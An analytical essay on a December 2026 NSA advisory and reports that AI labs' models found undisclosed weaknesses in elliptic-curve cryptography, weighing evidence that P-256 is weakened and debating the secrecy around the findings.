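Valsorda finds support in the entry on pairings. Most pairing systems use a group of about 2^256 points, so a general attack on 256-bit curves would work on them too. This includes some systems whose names suggest a larger group, such as the popular curve BLS12-381, which has a 255-bit group. But the NSA already had a reason to distrust pairings, because in 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster attack on them that cut the estimated security of one widely used pairing curve from 128 bits to roughly 100.

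The EdDSA entry also supports the argument less than it seems to, because EdDSA covers more than Ed25519. Valsorda treats the entry as a reference to Ed25519, which the post describes as the only EdDSA scheme in NIST's specifications, but NIST's signature standard, FIPS 186-5, also includes Ed448, which uses a 448-bit curve, larger than P-384. If the NSA had meant to list curves that are too small to trust, it would have had no reason to include Ed448, whereas a list of unapproved algorithms would include it automatically.

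The omission of P-521 points the other way. The NSA's (2021) sheet of CNSA 1.0 algorithms specified only P-384 for elliptic-curve key exchange, so an author who simply copied that entry would have told operators to look for P-521 as well. Unless a later revision had already allowed P-521, someone decided that the larger curve could stay, which at least suggests that they considered curve size.

### What the NSA lets operators keep

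RSA is missing from the list of examples. The NSA also offers 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 for roots of trust when operators update their infrastructure, and allows 2,048-bit RSA for older equipment. Valsorda reads all this as advice to stop using 256-bit curves in particular.

The NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA but tells operators to look for P-256, even though P-256 is the stronger of the two by the best published attacks, with about 128 bits of security to RSA's 112 or so. Valsorda similarly recommends ML-DSA if possible, otherwise 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, and 2,048-bit RSA if even those are unavailable, and he leaves out P-256 entirely. Ranking 2,048-bit RSA above P-256 would be right if a new attack had reduced P-256's security below 112 bits. It would also be natural for an agency that knows some old devices support only 2,048-bit RSA, and the NSA gives "legacy support" as its reason.

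The permission to use hybrids is harder to interpret. Valsorda takes it as a hurried endorsement of X25519MLKEM768. Recommending a hybrid that contains a suspect curve can make sense, because the combination is secure as long as ML-KEM is. However, the NSA's sentence refers operators to an internet standard without mentioning X25519MLKEM768, and there is also a hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024, both of which appear on the NSA's own lists. Haste is a plausible motive for the permission, but the idea that a broken curve caused the haste is conjecture.

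### Why Valsorda infers a classical attack

The NSA describes the discoveries, which it attributes to AI companies, as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". Valsorda argues that a new quantum algorithm alone could not be a significant threat, because nobody has a machine to run it on. A quantum threat would also need a big advance in hardware, which the agencies don't mention, so the remaining possibility is an attack that runs on ordinary computers.

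This is one of the stronger steps in the argument. The word "alongside" separates the discoveries from the quantum threat. The interim choices also fit, because moving from P-256 to P-384 might help a great deal against a classical attack but does little against Shor's algorithm, which needs only a somewhat larger quantum computer for the larger curve.

This argument has a gap, because an AI company could have found a quantum attack that would let a smaller machine break elliptic curves, years earlier than expected. An agency that plans decades ahead might well call that a significant threat, even with no new hardware in sight. AI companies do find quantum algorithms, such as the lattice attack that Anthropic published that same week, although Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, jokes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that it needs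 a quantum computer larger than the universe. So the documents suggest a classical attack fairly strongly but don't state it.

### Valsorda's verdicts and first steps

| Algorithms | In the NSA's advisory | Valsorda's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | To look for, by elimination | Likely broken or much weaker than believed |
| X25519 and Ed25519 | To look for, by elimination and as EdDSA | Likely broken or much weaker than believed |
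| Pairing-based schemes | To look for, by name | A further hint of trouble with 256-bit curves |
| DSA and old Diffie-Hellman groups | To look for, by name | Already nearly gone from the web, and no loss |
| P-384 | Acceptable for roots in the interim | Might be fine as a stopgap |
| RSA | 3,072 bits for roots, 2,048 for some old equipment | Might be fine as a stopgap |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | The destination | Fine, and needed much sooner than planned |

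The favourable verdict on ML-KEM and ML-DSA rests partly on the wording of the advisory. Its main message is simply to adopt PQC, and a footnote explains that CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's specific guidance for NSS. Valsorda takes this to suggest that the NSA has no new concern about either algorithm. This is weak evidence, because the NSA tells NSS owners in the main text of its press release to prioritise CNSA 2.0. Valsorda also writes that AI companies have clearly been attacking lattices and that the theoretical result is the best they found. It is the best result they have published, but they may have found stronger ones.

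Valsorda's first priority is to stop using 256-bit curves on their own for key exchange, which in practice means switching TLS connections to X25519MLKEM768. Signatures come next and are harder, because a browser or device accepts a signature that leads back to any root it trusts, so an attacker can target the weakest root. Adding a post-quantum root therefore doesn't protect users until the vulnerable roots are removed.

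Organisations that run their own certificate authorities should move them to ML-DSA, or to 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 only if they can't. Public websites depend on outside authorities, so their operators should prepare to replace certificates and update the software that fetches them. For SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, Valsorda recommends OpenSSH 10.6 and new keys that combine ML-DSA with Ed25519.

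Valsorda puts all this ahead of any other cryptographic work, though perhaps not ahead of fixing bugs that let intruders run their own code on a machine. The list ends with contingency plans in case attacks on elliptic curves, RSA or both improve within weeks or months, which suggests that Valsorda is not sure RSA is safe.

### Prince's broader warning

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, is the most prominent person to say publicly that they know more. On Tuesday, the day before the warning, Prince told Nolan (2026) in an interview for *‘This isn’t over’* that the mathematical breakthroughs announced by AI labs had been "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption. He added that such a result would need careful review and that the labs would have to share it with critical parties before publishing.

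That doesn't contradict Prince's post on X the next day about a briefing, because the interview covers only what the labs had announced. It doesn't show whether Cloudflare already knew.

Prince also suggested on X that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum" for the new standards (post reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). This sounds like a hint at a classical attack, but it may just be a phrase Prince likes, having used nearly the same one with Nolan the day before while talking about AI and mathematics in general.

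Prince and Valsorda disagree mainly about RSA and P-384. Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk, with no exception for larger keys. For example, a company might use P-256 for its internal certificates and have suppliers that don't yet support ML-DSA. On Valsorda's reading, it would gain something by moving to 3,072-bit RSA in the meantime. On Prince's advice, the company would be replacing one suspect algorithm with another and might do better to save the effort for ML-DSA.

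Prince's cautious advice should not be treated as a leak about factoring, and a short reply on X leaves little room to distinguish between curve sizes. Still, Prince says that Cloudflare has had a briefing and Valsorda does not claim to have had one, so Valsorda's "might" about RSA should be read as only a possibility.

Forbes contributor Paul Tassi accused Prince of "vagueposting about the end of the internet", as Landymore (2026) reports in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*. Cloudflare does have a commercial interest in such warnings. It has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, and its shares rose 15% on the day after Prince's warning. But Cloudflare (2026) also moved its own deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. That commitment is better evidence of what the company believes than posts on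 X.

### Leaks and the decision about Chrome

Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who could explain the discoveries are staying quiet. British officials, however, confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, according to a report by Connor Jones in The Register that Tsai quotes. They also said there was no immediate threat. If they are right about the undisclosed discovery, the findings must include more than the published lattice attack.

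Schneier then updated his post expressing surprise at the NSA's advice. A "reliable source" had told him that P-256 "was broken" and that other things were safe for now, according to the update quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Schneier didn't know the details and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They would call P-256 broken if an attack took 2^110 steps instead of 2^128, even though nobody could carry it out. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not affect RSA, according to Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026).

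These reports support Valsorda over Prince on RSA, but they are second-hand and anonymous. They also support only half of Valsorda's claim about curves. P-256 is the only curve that appears consistently in the leaks, and int08h knows of only one anonymous source that adds Curve25519. An attack that depended only on the size of the group would work on both curves, but one that exploited something specific to P-256, such as the special form of its prime, might not work on Curve25519.

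Google's action on December 3 is the strongest sign so far of trouble with P-256. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Visitors to a site that still depends on one of those keys will see a full-page warning. Hurst (2026) calculates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that uses such a key. Companies don't usually set a three-month deadline that affects a quarter of the web's certificates without a pressing reason.

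The details fit Valsorda's reading well. Certificate authorities can move to P-384 or RSA, so Google is treating both as good enough for now. It still recommends X25519MLKEM768 for key exchange to protect traffic from "emerging attacks".

Chrome will not reject a website's own P-256 key, although Google strongly encourages operators to replace it. This policy would make sense if each key took a lot of work to break, because a forged signature from a website's key lets an attacker impersonate one site, while one from a certificate authority's key can produce certificates for almost any site. But this is a guess about Google's reasons. Google cites "increased urgency" and does not say that anyone has broken P-256. It signed the companies' statement, so it may have had a briefing, or it may have read the same advisory as Valsorda and decided not to wait.

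### Other readings of the same evidence

Bellovin largely agrees with Valsorda. In SMBlog, Bellovin infers that an AI system has produced an algorithm "about good enough to threaten these curves" and that AI has made no progress on factoring, since the NSA still accepts RSA. Bellovin also allows that someone may have proved factoring to be hard. These inferences rely on Valsorda's analysis of the advisory, which Bellovin calls the best available, so they are not independent confirmation.

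Others think the list doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Hurst, who trusts Valsorda's judgement, read it "with less confidence" because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi considers the absence of P-256 weak evidence for the same reason, according to int08h. Both wrote on December 2, before Google's announcement and Schneier's update, neither of which depends on how one reads the list.

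Outside the briefings, even people who accept that P-256 is weaker don't know what kind of attack is possible. int08h asks what an attacker would need besides the public key. If the attacker needs a large collection of signatures from one device, the attack threatens heavily used signing keys but not a key exchange that makes a new key for every connection. If the attacker needs a huge table, computed once for a whole curve, breaking the first key would take a great deal of computation and breaking later ones much less. The worst case would be an attack that needs nothing else and works on every 256-bit curve.

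Wang has the boldest theory, that the NSA has known about the weakness since 2015 or earlier and AI has rediscovered it. The NSA removed P-256 from its approved algorithms that year. It required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA, and it advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. The NSA said it was responding to progress in quantum computing, but Wang finds this explanation unconvincing because a quantum computer would break RSA too. Wang also asks how the NSA could trust P-384 now if it had learned of the attack only weeks ago. Wang says that Alfred Menezes, a leading researcher on elliptic curves, suspects the same.

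If the theory is right, Western intelligence agencies may have been able to decrypt selected internet traffic for years. But the evidence is thin. The NSA could offer P-384 as a stopgap without being certain about it, and a cautious agency might have wanted a larger margin in 2015 even if it knew of no attack.

Wang also counts the NSA's long opposition to hybrids as a clue, arguing that the agency saw no point in adding a curve it knew to be weak. Valsorda instead finds the NSA's old explanation, that it wanted to avoid the extra complexity, more believable now, because the agency allowed hybrids as soon as it was in a hurry.

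## The argument that no break has been shown

By December 6, four days after the warning, nobody had published the attack, a test of it or the name of any algorithm it affects. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the AI companies nor the US government had explained whether the flaws only weaken the mathematics or defeat it completely. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

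The argument for calm has support beyond the lack of news. The agencies deny an immediate and widespread threat, and at least the NSA knows what the companies found. The list that started the alarm about 256-bit curves contains only algorithms that the NSA had already excluded from National Security Systems. Almost all other claims about broken curves come from inference or anonymous sources.

### What a demonstration would look like

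A full break is easy to prove, because the attacker can run it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about two earlier AI findings, describes a July attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack ran in a few hours, so anyone could take the code and check that it recovered keys and signed real messages. A subtler speed-up against AES was much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help in such cases, but only if it proves the right theorem.

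Someone who could break P-256 could prove it without revealing the method. They could derive a point on the curve from the morning's newspaper headlines, so that nobody could have chosen the private key in advance, and then publish the matching key. Nobody has publicly given such a proof, which anyone with a laptop could check in under a second.

The lack of a public demonstration would be stronger evidence against a break if the finders were trying to convince the public, but they are deliberately withholding their methods. It is also consistent with either a practical attack that someone is keeping secret or a theoretical one that no computer could finish. So it is a good reason not to call P-256 broken, but only weak evidence that the curve is safe.

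According to the same blog post, AI models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. On December 2 this was a fair reason to doubt an unpublished discovery, but it is a weaker one now that a British official has called the discovery valid and two companies have reported finding weaknesses separately.

### Weakened and broken

Some of the alarm came from rumours, unrelated to the NSA, that spread in the days before the warning. They claimed that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, objects that even a proof that P equals NP would not by itself break any encryption. The effect would depend on how efficient the resulting methods were. For example, a method that takes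 n^100 steps on an n-bit key counts as efficient in complexity theory, but on a 256-bit key it would take 2^800 steps, far more than the 2^128 steps of the attack that is already well known.

Knodel makes the same point about smaller results, arguing that weakening a mathematical assumption is not the same as breaking a standard built on it. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, explained in ABC News' *Why you don't need to panic about encryption* (2026) that designers aim for very high levels of security, so an algorithm can be weakened somewhat and still do its job. He saw no cause for immediate alarm and said the episode showed the field working properly, since cryptographers invite attackers to look for flaws. Ian Miers of the University of Maryland compared an algorithm to a door whose builder estimates how hard an attacker can kick, then adds a large safety margin.

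The two experts are right about how cryptographers design systems, but neither claims to know how serious this weakness is. P-256 would count as having a "weakness" whether it had lost 18 bits of security or 48. A machine performing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 41 million years to break one key if the loss were 18 bits, but only two weeks if it were 48.

### When the NSA dropped P-256

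The NSA approved P-256 for classified information in 2005, as part of a set of public algorithms called Suite B. P-256, AES with a 128-bit key and the hash function SHA-256 could protect information up to the Secret level, while Top Secret information required P-384, AES with a 256-bit key and SHA-384.

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms. In the meantime it replaced the two strengths with a single set for everything up to Top Secret, which became CNSA 1.0 and did not include P-256. The committee that makes policy for National Security Systems made the new list binding in October 2016. In September 2022 the NSA announced CNSA 2.0, which contains no elliptic curves. By the time of the advisory, the NSA had excluded P-256 for more than 11 years.

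| Algorithm | Suite B (2005) | CNSA 1.0 (2015) | CNSA 2.0 (2022) | Advisory (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Up to Secret | No | No | To look for, by elimination |
| P-384 | Up to Top Secret | Yes | No | Acceptable for roots in the interim |
| X25519 and Ed25519 | No | No | No | To look for |
| DSA and pairing-based schemes | No | No | No | To look for |
| 3,072-bit RSA | No | Yes | No | Acceptable for roots in the interim |
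| 2,048-bit RSA | No | No | No | Tolerated in some older equipment |

Neither CNSA list included any of the examples that the NSA gave in December. This is consistent with the idea that the agency was only restating its policy, which would explain its choice of examples without any new attack. Operators who had followed the NSA's rules since 2015 should have found few of these examples in their systems.

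The fit isn't perfect. The NSA left P-521 out of its examples, and also 2,048-bit RSA, which neither CNSA list approves and which operators are much more likely to encounter than pairing-based cryptography. If the NSA was just giving examples of unapproved algorithms, it had good reason to mention 2,048-bit RSA. The omission may mean nothing, since the NSA introduced its examples with "e.g.", but it slightly favours Valsorda's view that the advisory is aimed at the smaller curves.

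The history also weakens Wang's theory that the NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 because it secretly knew of an attack. The agency dropped 128-bit AES and SHA-256 in the same decision, and few people would infer that it had broken those too. The agency was merging two security strengths into one, which explains all three removals. The merger doesn't explain why the agency set a lower bar for RSA, so Wang can still point to that oddity.

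### Ordinary reasons for an urgent tone

The advisory's tone may also reflect how slowly the institutions that have to follow it change. Hurst bets on the simple explanation that AI is getting better at mathematics and the federal government knows how long it takes to change its own systems. Hurst's example is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address book so that an attacker cannot send visitors to a false address. Agencies already had guidance and a pilot to practise on when the White House budget office told them to adopt it by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, NIST's public scans still find federal domains without signatures.

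An agency with that experience might well issue a warning before anyone has a working attack. A public advisory also helps engineers who want updatable hardware persuade their purchasing departments to pay for it. The advisory's date has an ordinary explanation too, since the CNSA 2.0 rule for new purchases was due to take effect on January 1.

In the R Street Institute's analysis, Mark Dalton calls the added urgency welcome but "slightly alarmist", because operators face the same slow modernisation however serious the discoveries are. But the slow pace of modernisation is poor evidence that the danger is small. Dalton also finds the tone strange because the NSA is not known for exaggeration, but that reputation is a reason to take the warning seriously.

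None of this explains the discoveries. Hurst accepted on the first day that the joint statement contained something new, and argued only that readers could not tell from the public wording what it was.

### The risk to the public

Edoardo Persichetti, the mathematician who told Paoletto that the warning was rare, nevertheless thought the public was "not directly affected now". Individuals have nothing to fix because they don't design the systems. Persichetti was more worried about information that has to stay secret for a long time than about brief checks such as logging in to a bank. Persichetti saw AI mainly as an accelerator that might quickly find an improvement that would take human researchers years.

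The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the breakthroughs may pose a serious risk to encryption, but considered the danger neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). In *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), an unnamed US official said that nobody was draining bank accounts and people did not need to hoard food.

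These assurances answer the wilder rumours online, but they are compatible with a costly attack on P-256 that only a state could afford.

### Whether the agencies meant the lattice papers

For a day or two, a more reassuring explanation was that the agencies were referring to Anthropic's papers. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and on Wednesday the agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries. Anthropic had shown its work to the US government before publishing, which matched the agencies' account of responsible disclosure. If the agencies meant those papers, the discovery was already public and had no practical consequences.

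Four pieces of evidence counted against this explanation, and they are not equally strong:

- **The plural.** The NSA credited "companies", and the lattice papers came from Anthropic alone. This is suggestive, but officials can use a plural loosely.
- **"Currently in use".** The phrase sounds like a reference to RSA and elliptic curves. However, browsers and servers already use ML-KEM in hybrids, so on its own it excludes very little.
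- **The advice.** The NSA told operators to move to the very algorithms that the lattice papers concern. If those papers had prompted the warning, the agency would have been urging people towards the problem. This was the best argument available on December 2.
- **The British response.** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already dismissed the lattice research as a threat to PQC and told organisations to keep to their timelines, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. That article appeared hours before the US warning. By the end of the day the centre was advising "urgent action", which would be odd if it had learned nothing new.

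On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, largely refuted this argument. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he told journalists the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He called it new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so his account confirms that the discovery exists but is not an independent source for what the Americans know.

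On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies confirmed that the government was referring to these findings on December 2 and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, so the lattice explanation is wrong.

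### What the later statements confirm

The joint statement also rules out the version of the policy explanation in which no new finding prompted the warning. The NSA may still have copied its list of algorithms from old rules.

The companies say the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and have always existed. This rules out another harmless possibility, a bug in one company's software that a patch could fix, because a mathematical weakness affects every correct implementation of an algorithm. The companies also say that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. That fits a weakness in elliptic curves well, but it would also fit one in RSA.

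They do not claim a break. They also don't deny one, and the official denials differ in what they cover:

| Source | Date | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| ONCD, NSA and CISA | December 2 | An "immediate and widespread" threat to the cryptography |
| Whitehouse, for the NCSC | December 3 | Any immediate threat |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | December 5 | An immediate threat to the public |

Whitehouse's denial is the broadest, and it partly clarifies the American wording, which could have allowed for an attack that was immediate but rare. But he also expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. No official has said whether 256-bit curves are the affected algorithms.

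Johnson reads the companies' statement as strongly suggesting that their technology is not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. This goes a little further than the statement. A company could believe that the public faces no immediate threat because an attack is years away, or because only its own researchers know how to carry it out.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear somewhat concerned, since they are bringing forward their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That doesn't prove they can break anything, because they also mention how fast AI is advancing and that other countries have laboratories. But it would be an expensive response to a result they expected to stay theoretical.

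### What people who urge calm still advise

Hardly anyone who makes this argument recommends waiting. Geller's experts wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly even though they saw no evidence of a break. Hurst, who doubts that the advisory reveals an attack on the curves, would turn on hybrid key exchange now for any traffic that must stay confidential for years. Hurst expects that by the time everyone agrees an attack is practical, organisations will wish they had started years earlier.

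Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, because people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything. He was firmer with organisations, some of which had treated Britain's deadlines as optional because a quantum computer might never arrive. He said the discovery should end that excuse.

The remaining disagreement is about speed. The NCSC still gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have given themselves until mid-2027.

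## The dispute over keeping the findings secret

In the joint statement of December 5, which Anthropic and OpenAI each posted, the companies say they reported the weaknesses to the US government promptly and have since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings, so everyone outside the briefings has to plan without the details. They have also tightened security around their most capable models. Both are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

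Anthropic has published other attacks. *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) describes the July results, in which the company's model Claude found weaknesses in post-quantum candidates and in reduced versions of AES. In November the company published its lattice papers, which outside cryptographers judged to be no threat to cryptography in use. The companies seem to withhold only attacks on cryptography that people already rely on.

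### The case for withholding details

Publishing an attack lets criminals try it the same day, while a bank may need years to replace the broken algorithm.

Security researchers handle the same problem in software through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser tells the maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and the finder publishes the details once users have had a chance to install it. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the maker can't ignore the report. In May 2023, NIST issued guidelines for federal agencies that receive such reports, and CircleID (2023) calls the guidelines critically important for public cybersecurity.

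Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Mythos had found a flaw in video software that its makers had tested more than five million times. Black Belt News Network reported that Anthropic shared a version of the model with Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and several security and networking companies in a project called Glasswing, so that defenders could start looking for flaws before attackers did.

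By those standards, the secrecy in December was fairly ordinary. The finders told the government, at least one company that carries much of the web's traffic was briefed, and the public got instructions. Most of those instructions are the same whatever the method of attack. For example, an engineer turning on hybrid key exchange changes the same setting whether the attack on the old curve takes 2^60 steps or 2^110.

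Some of the web can migrate as quickly as software flaws are fixed. Google gave certificate authorities 102 days to stop relying on P-256 keys in Chrome, not much longer than the typical deadline for disclosing a software vulnerability.

### Where the comparison with software flaws breaks down

An embargo on a software flaw ends when most users have the fix. A browser's maker can send a fix to every user, but no one can do that for an elliptic curve, which thousands of companies have built into payment cards, cars, door locks and servers. Replacing it will take years. Nobody can say when most users will have the replacement, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not tried to name a date.

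Even if the companies publish their method only after every server has moved to PQC, say by 2035, an eavesdropper could still use it on connections recorded in 2026. This is a reason to keep the method secret far longer than any software embargo, but secrecy protects those recordings only if nobody else finds the method in the meantime. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a decade of secrecy seems unlikely.

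The warning also helped rivals considerably. They now know that AI models can find weaknesses in the mathematics, and that these weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards. They can read the NSA's list of algorithms as easily as Valsorda did. A foreign laboratory that had hesitated to spend months of computing time on elliptic curves now has much less reason to hold back.

Finding the method is still the hard part, and most criminals can't train a frontier model or do the mathematics themselves. Keeping the method secret therefore probably protects people against criminals for longer than it protects them against states. But states are also the most likely to be storing other people's traffic.

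The companies could keep the method secret but name the algorithms and state how many bits of security each has lost, so that operators could rank their systems properly. The objection is that rivals would learn from an official figure which algorithms to attack and how much they could gain. That objection has been weaker since anonymous sources named P-256 and Google set a deadline for it. Withholding the name now mostly inconveniences people who follow official advice and ignore rumours.

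### The silence of the experts

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, published the most detailed criticism of the secrecy on December 4 and updated it on December 7. Soghoian complains that academic cryptographers have said almost nothing about the undisclosed findings. As Soghoian understands it, those who know are sworn to secrecy, and anyone who talks risks losing access to the most significant event in their field during their careers. The public therefore has to rely on "breadcrumbs" from people who may or may not have inside information.

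The best reply is that a briefing under embargo is better than no briefing. A cryptographer who has seen the attack can check it, point out when officials have misjudged it, and help prepare the replacement. If experts broke the embargo, companies would brief fewer of them next time.

That justifies keeping the method secret, but it doesn't explain why nobody can give an independent opinion on how serious the problem is. A small group of briefed academics could say publicly that they had checked the findings and agreed with the official assessment, which would tell a rival very little. Until then, only the agencies and the finders can vouch for the claim that there is no immediate threat.

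### The cost of panic

Soghoian's second argument is that secrecy could lead to a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. People are panicking without solid information, and Soghoian fears a repeat of the upgrades before the year 2000, when organisations around the world corrected software that stored years as two digits, but this time without years of planning and testing. As a warning, Soghoian cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, after network changes.

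Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, according to Soghoian's summary of his LinkedIn post. Joyce says they describe a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. On this view, reading the official documents calmly would ease the panic. Publishing more detail could also have increased it, since "P-256 is broken" is a much more frightening headline than "upgrade your cryptography".

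Soghoian has the stronger argument here, at least for operators. A hospital's IT department that is told to stay calm still doesn't know whether to replace the certificates on its infusion pumps this winter or in 2029. If it knew what an attack required and how much it cost, it could leave some of that work for a planned upgrade. Without that information it has to guess, and replacing everything early to be safe may be expensive.

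### Whether the NSA already knew

Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses have always existed, so Soghoian asks who found them first. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and outsiders know little about what those mathematicians have achieved since the Second World War. Soghoian says that nobody without access to classified information can tell whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses.

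The suspicion has a precedent. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. Its designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of similar messages. The NSA already knew the method, and IBM kept it secret after talking to the agency. Outside researchers rediscovered and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 why the company had kept quiet.

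The same story is also somewhat reassuring, because the designers had used their knowledge to strengthen the cipher. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers based on elliptic curves, is a less comforting case. The NSA promoted it, and NIST standardised it in 2006. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 pointed to a deliberate back door, and NIST withdrew the method the following year.

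The NSA's recent behaviour can't settle whether it had already been using the weakness. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories' progress "spooked" the agency and that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which a defender of the agency could take as a sign of surprise. But an agency that had quietly used the same weakness for years would also be alarmed to see companies find it. The question matters for trust, because an agency that had been reading traffic this way would have had its own reason to want the details kept secret.

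### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for this conflict of interest, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the competing interests of different parts of the government. When an agency learns of a flaw in a product that its maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The VEP grew out of a review by a working group on the government's cyber capabilities, which the George W. Bush administration set up in 2008, according to Ambastha.

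President Obama made disclosing flaws the default in January 2014. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret must make its case to a board drawn from several departments. The board's charter (United States Government, 2017) prioritizes protecting the public and core internet infrastructure through disclosure, unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

Soghoian argues that the process is tilted towards secrecy. Its design gives this some support, since the NSA both submits flaws and serves as the secretariat. There is also a record of bad decisions. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools that exploited flaws in network equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, concludes that the NSA almost certainly should have told those companies about the flaws. The following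 year criminals and foreign agents used another leaked NSA tool in WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that disrupted hospitals and shipping. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites both as examples of the risk in the government's use of such tools.

Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, also provides good evidence for the defence. At a hacker conference in 2016, Healey asked the audience how many flaws the NSA was keeping secret, Fortune (2016) reported. Most guessed hundreds and some guessed thousands, but Healey thought there were dozens.

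The NSA does sometimes disclose valuable flaws. In January 2020 it announced that it had found one in the part of Windows that checks elliptic-curve certificates and had reported it to Microsoft. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic or pass off malware as legitimate software. An attack on P-256 signatures would allow similar things. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* warns against reading too much into that one disclosure.

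The White House defended the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017 by saying that the government needs to keep some capability against very capable opponents whose actions might otherwise go undetected. This is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't check how often it leads to a decision for secrecy. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) finds that the process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. *Vulnerabilities Equities Process and Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Friends Blog, notes that people without a clearance can only take the word of those who run it. The evidence doesn't show a consistent bias towards secrecy, but it does show why assurances from inside the process persuade so few people.

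The VEP is also a poor fit for the December findings. The government uses it to decide what to do with flaws it knows about, and the usual remedy is to tell the maker. Private companies made the December discoveries and could have published them themselves. The agencies haven't said whether they put the findings through the process. If the NSA had found the same weakness years earlier, a decision to keep it secret would have been the kind the process exists to review.

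### Who should speak for the government

Soghoian wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government on civilian encryption, and wants cryptographers to receive briefings they are free to discuss. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information, even though much of the field regards it as a malicious actor. NIST's only statement appeared late on December 3, and Soghoian found no link to it from the agency's home page or news pages. The statement named no algorithms and did not seem to cover the private disclosures.

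The argument is also persuasive outside the United States, because a German hospital or an Indian bank has good reason to follow a standards body and some reason to be wary of a foreign intelligence service that breaks codes.

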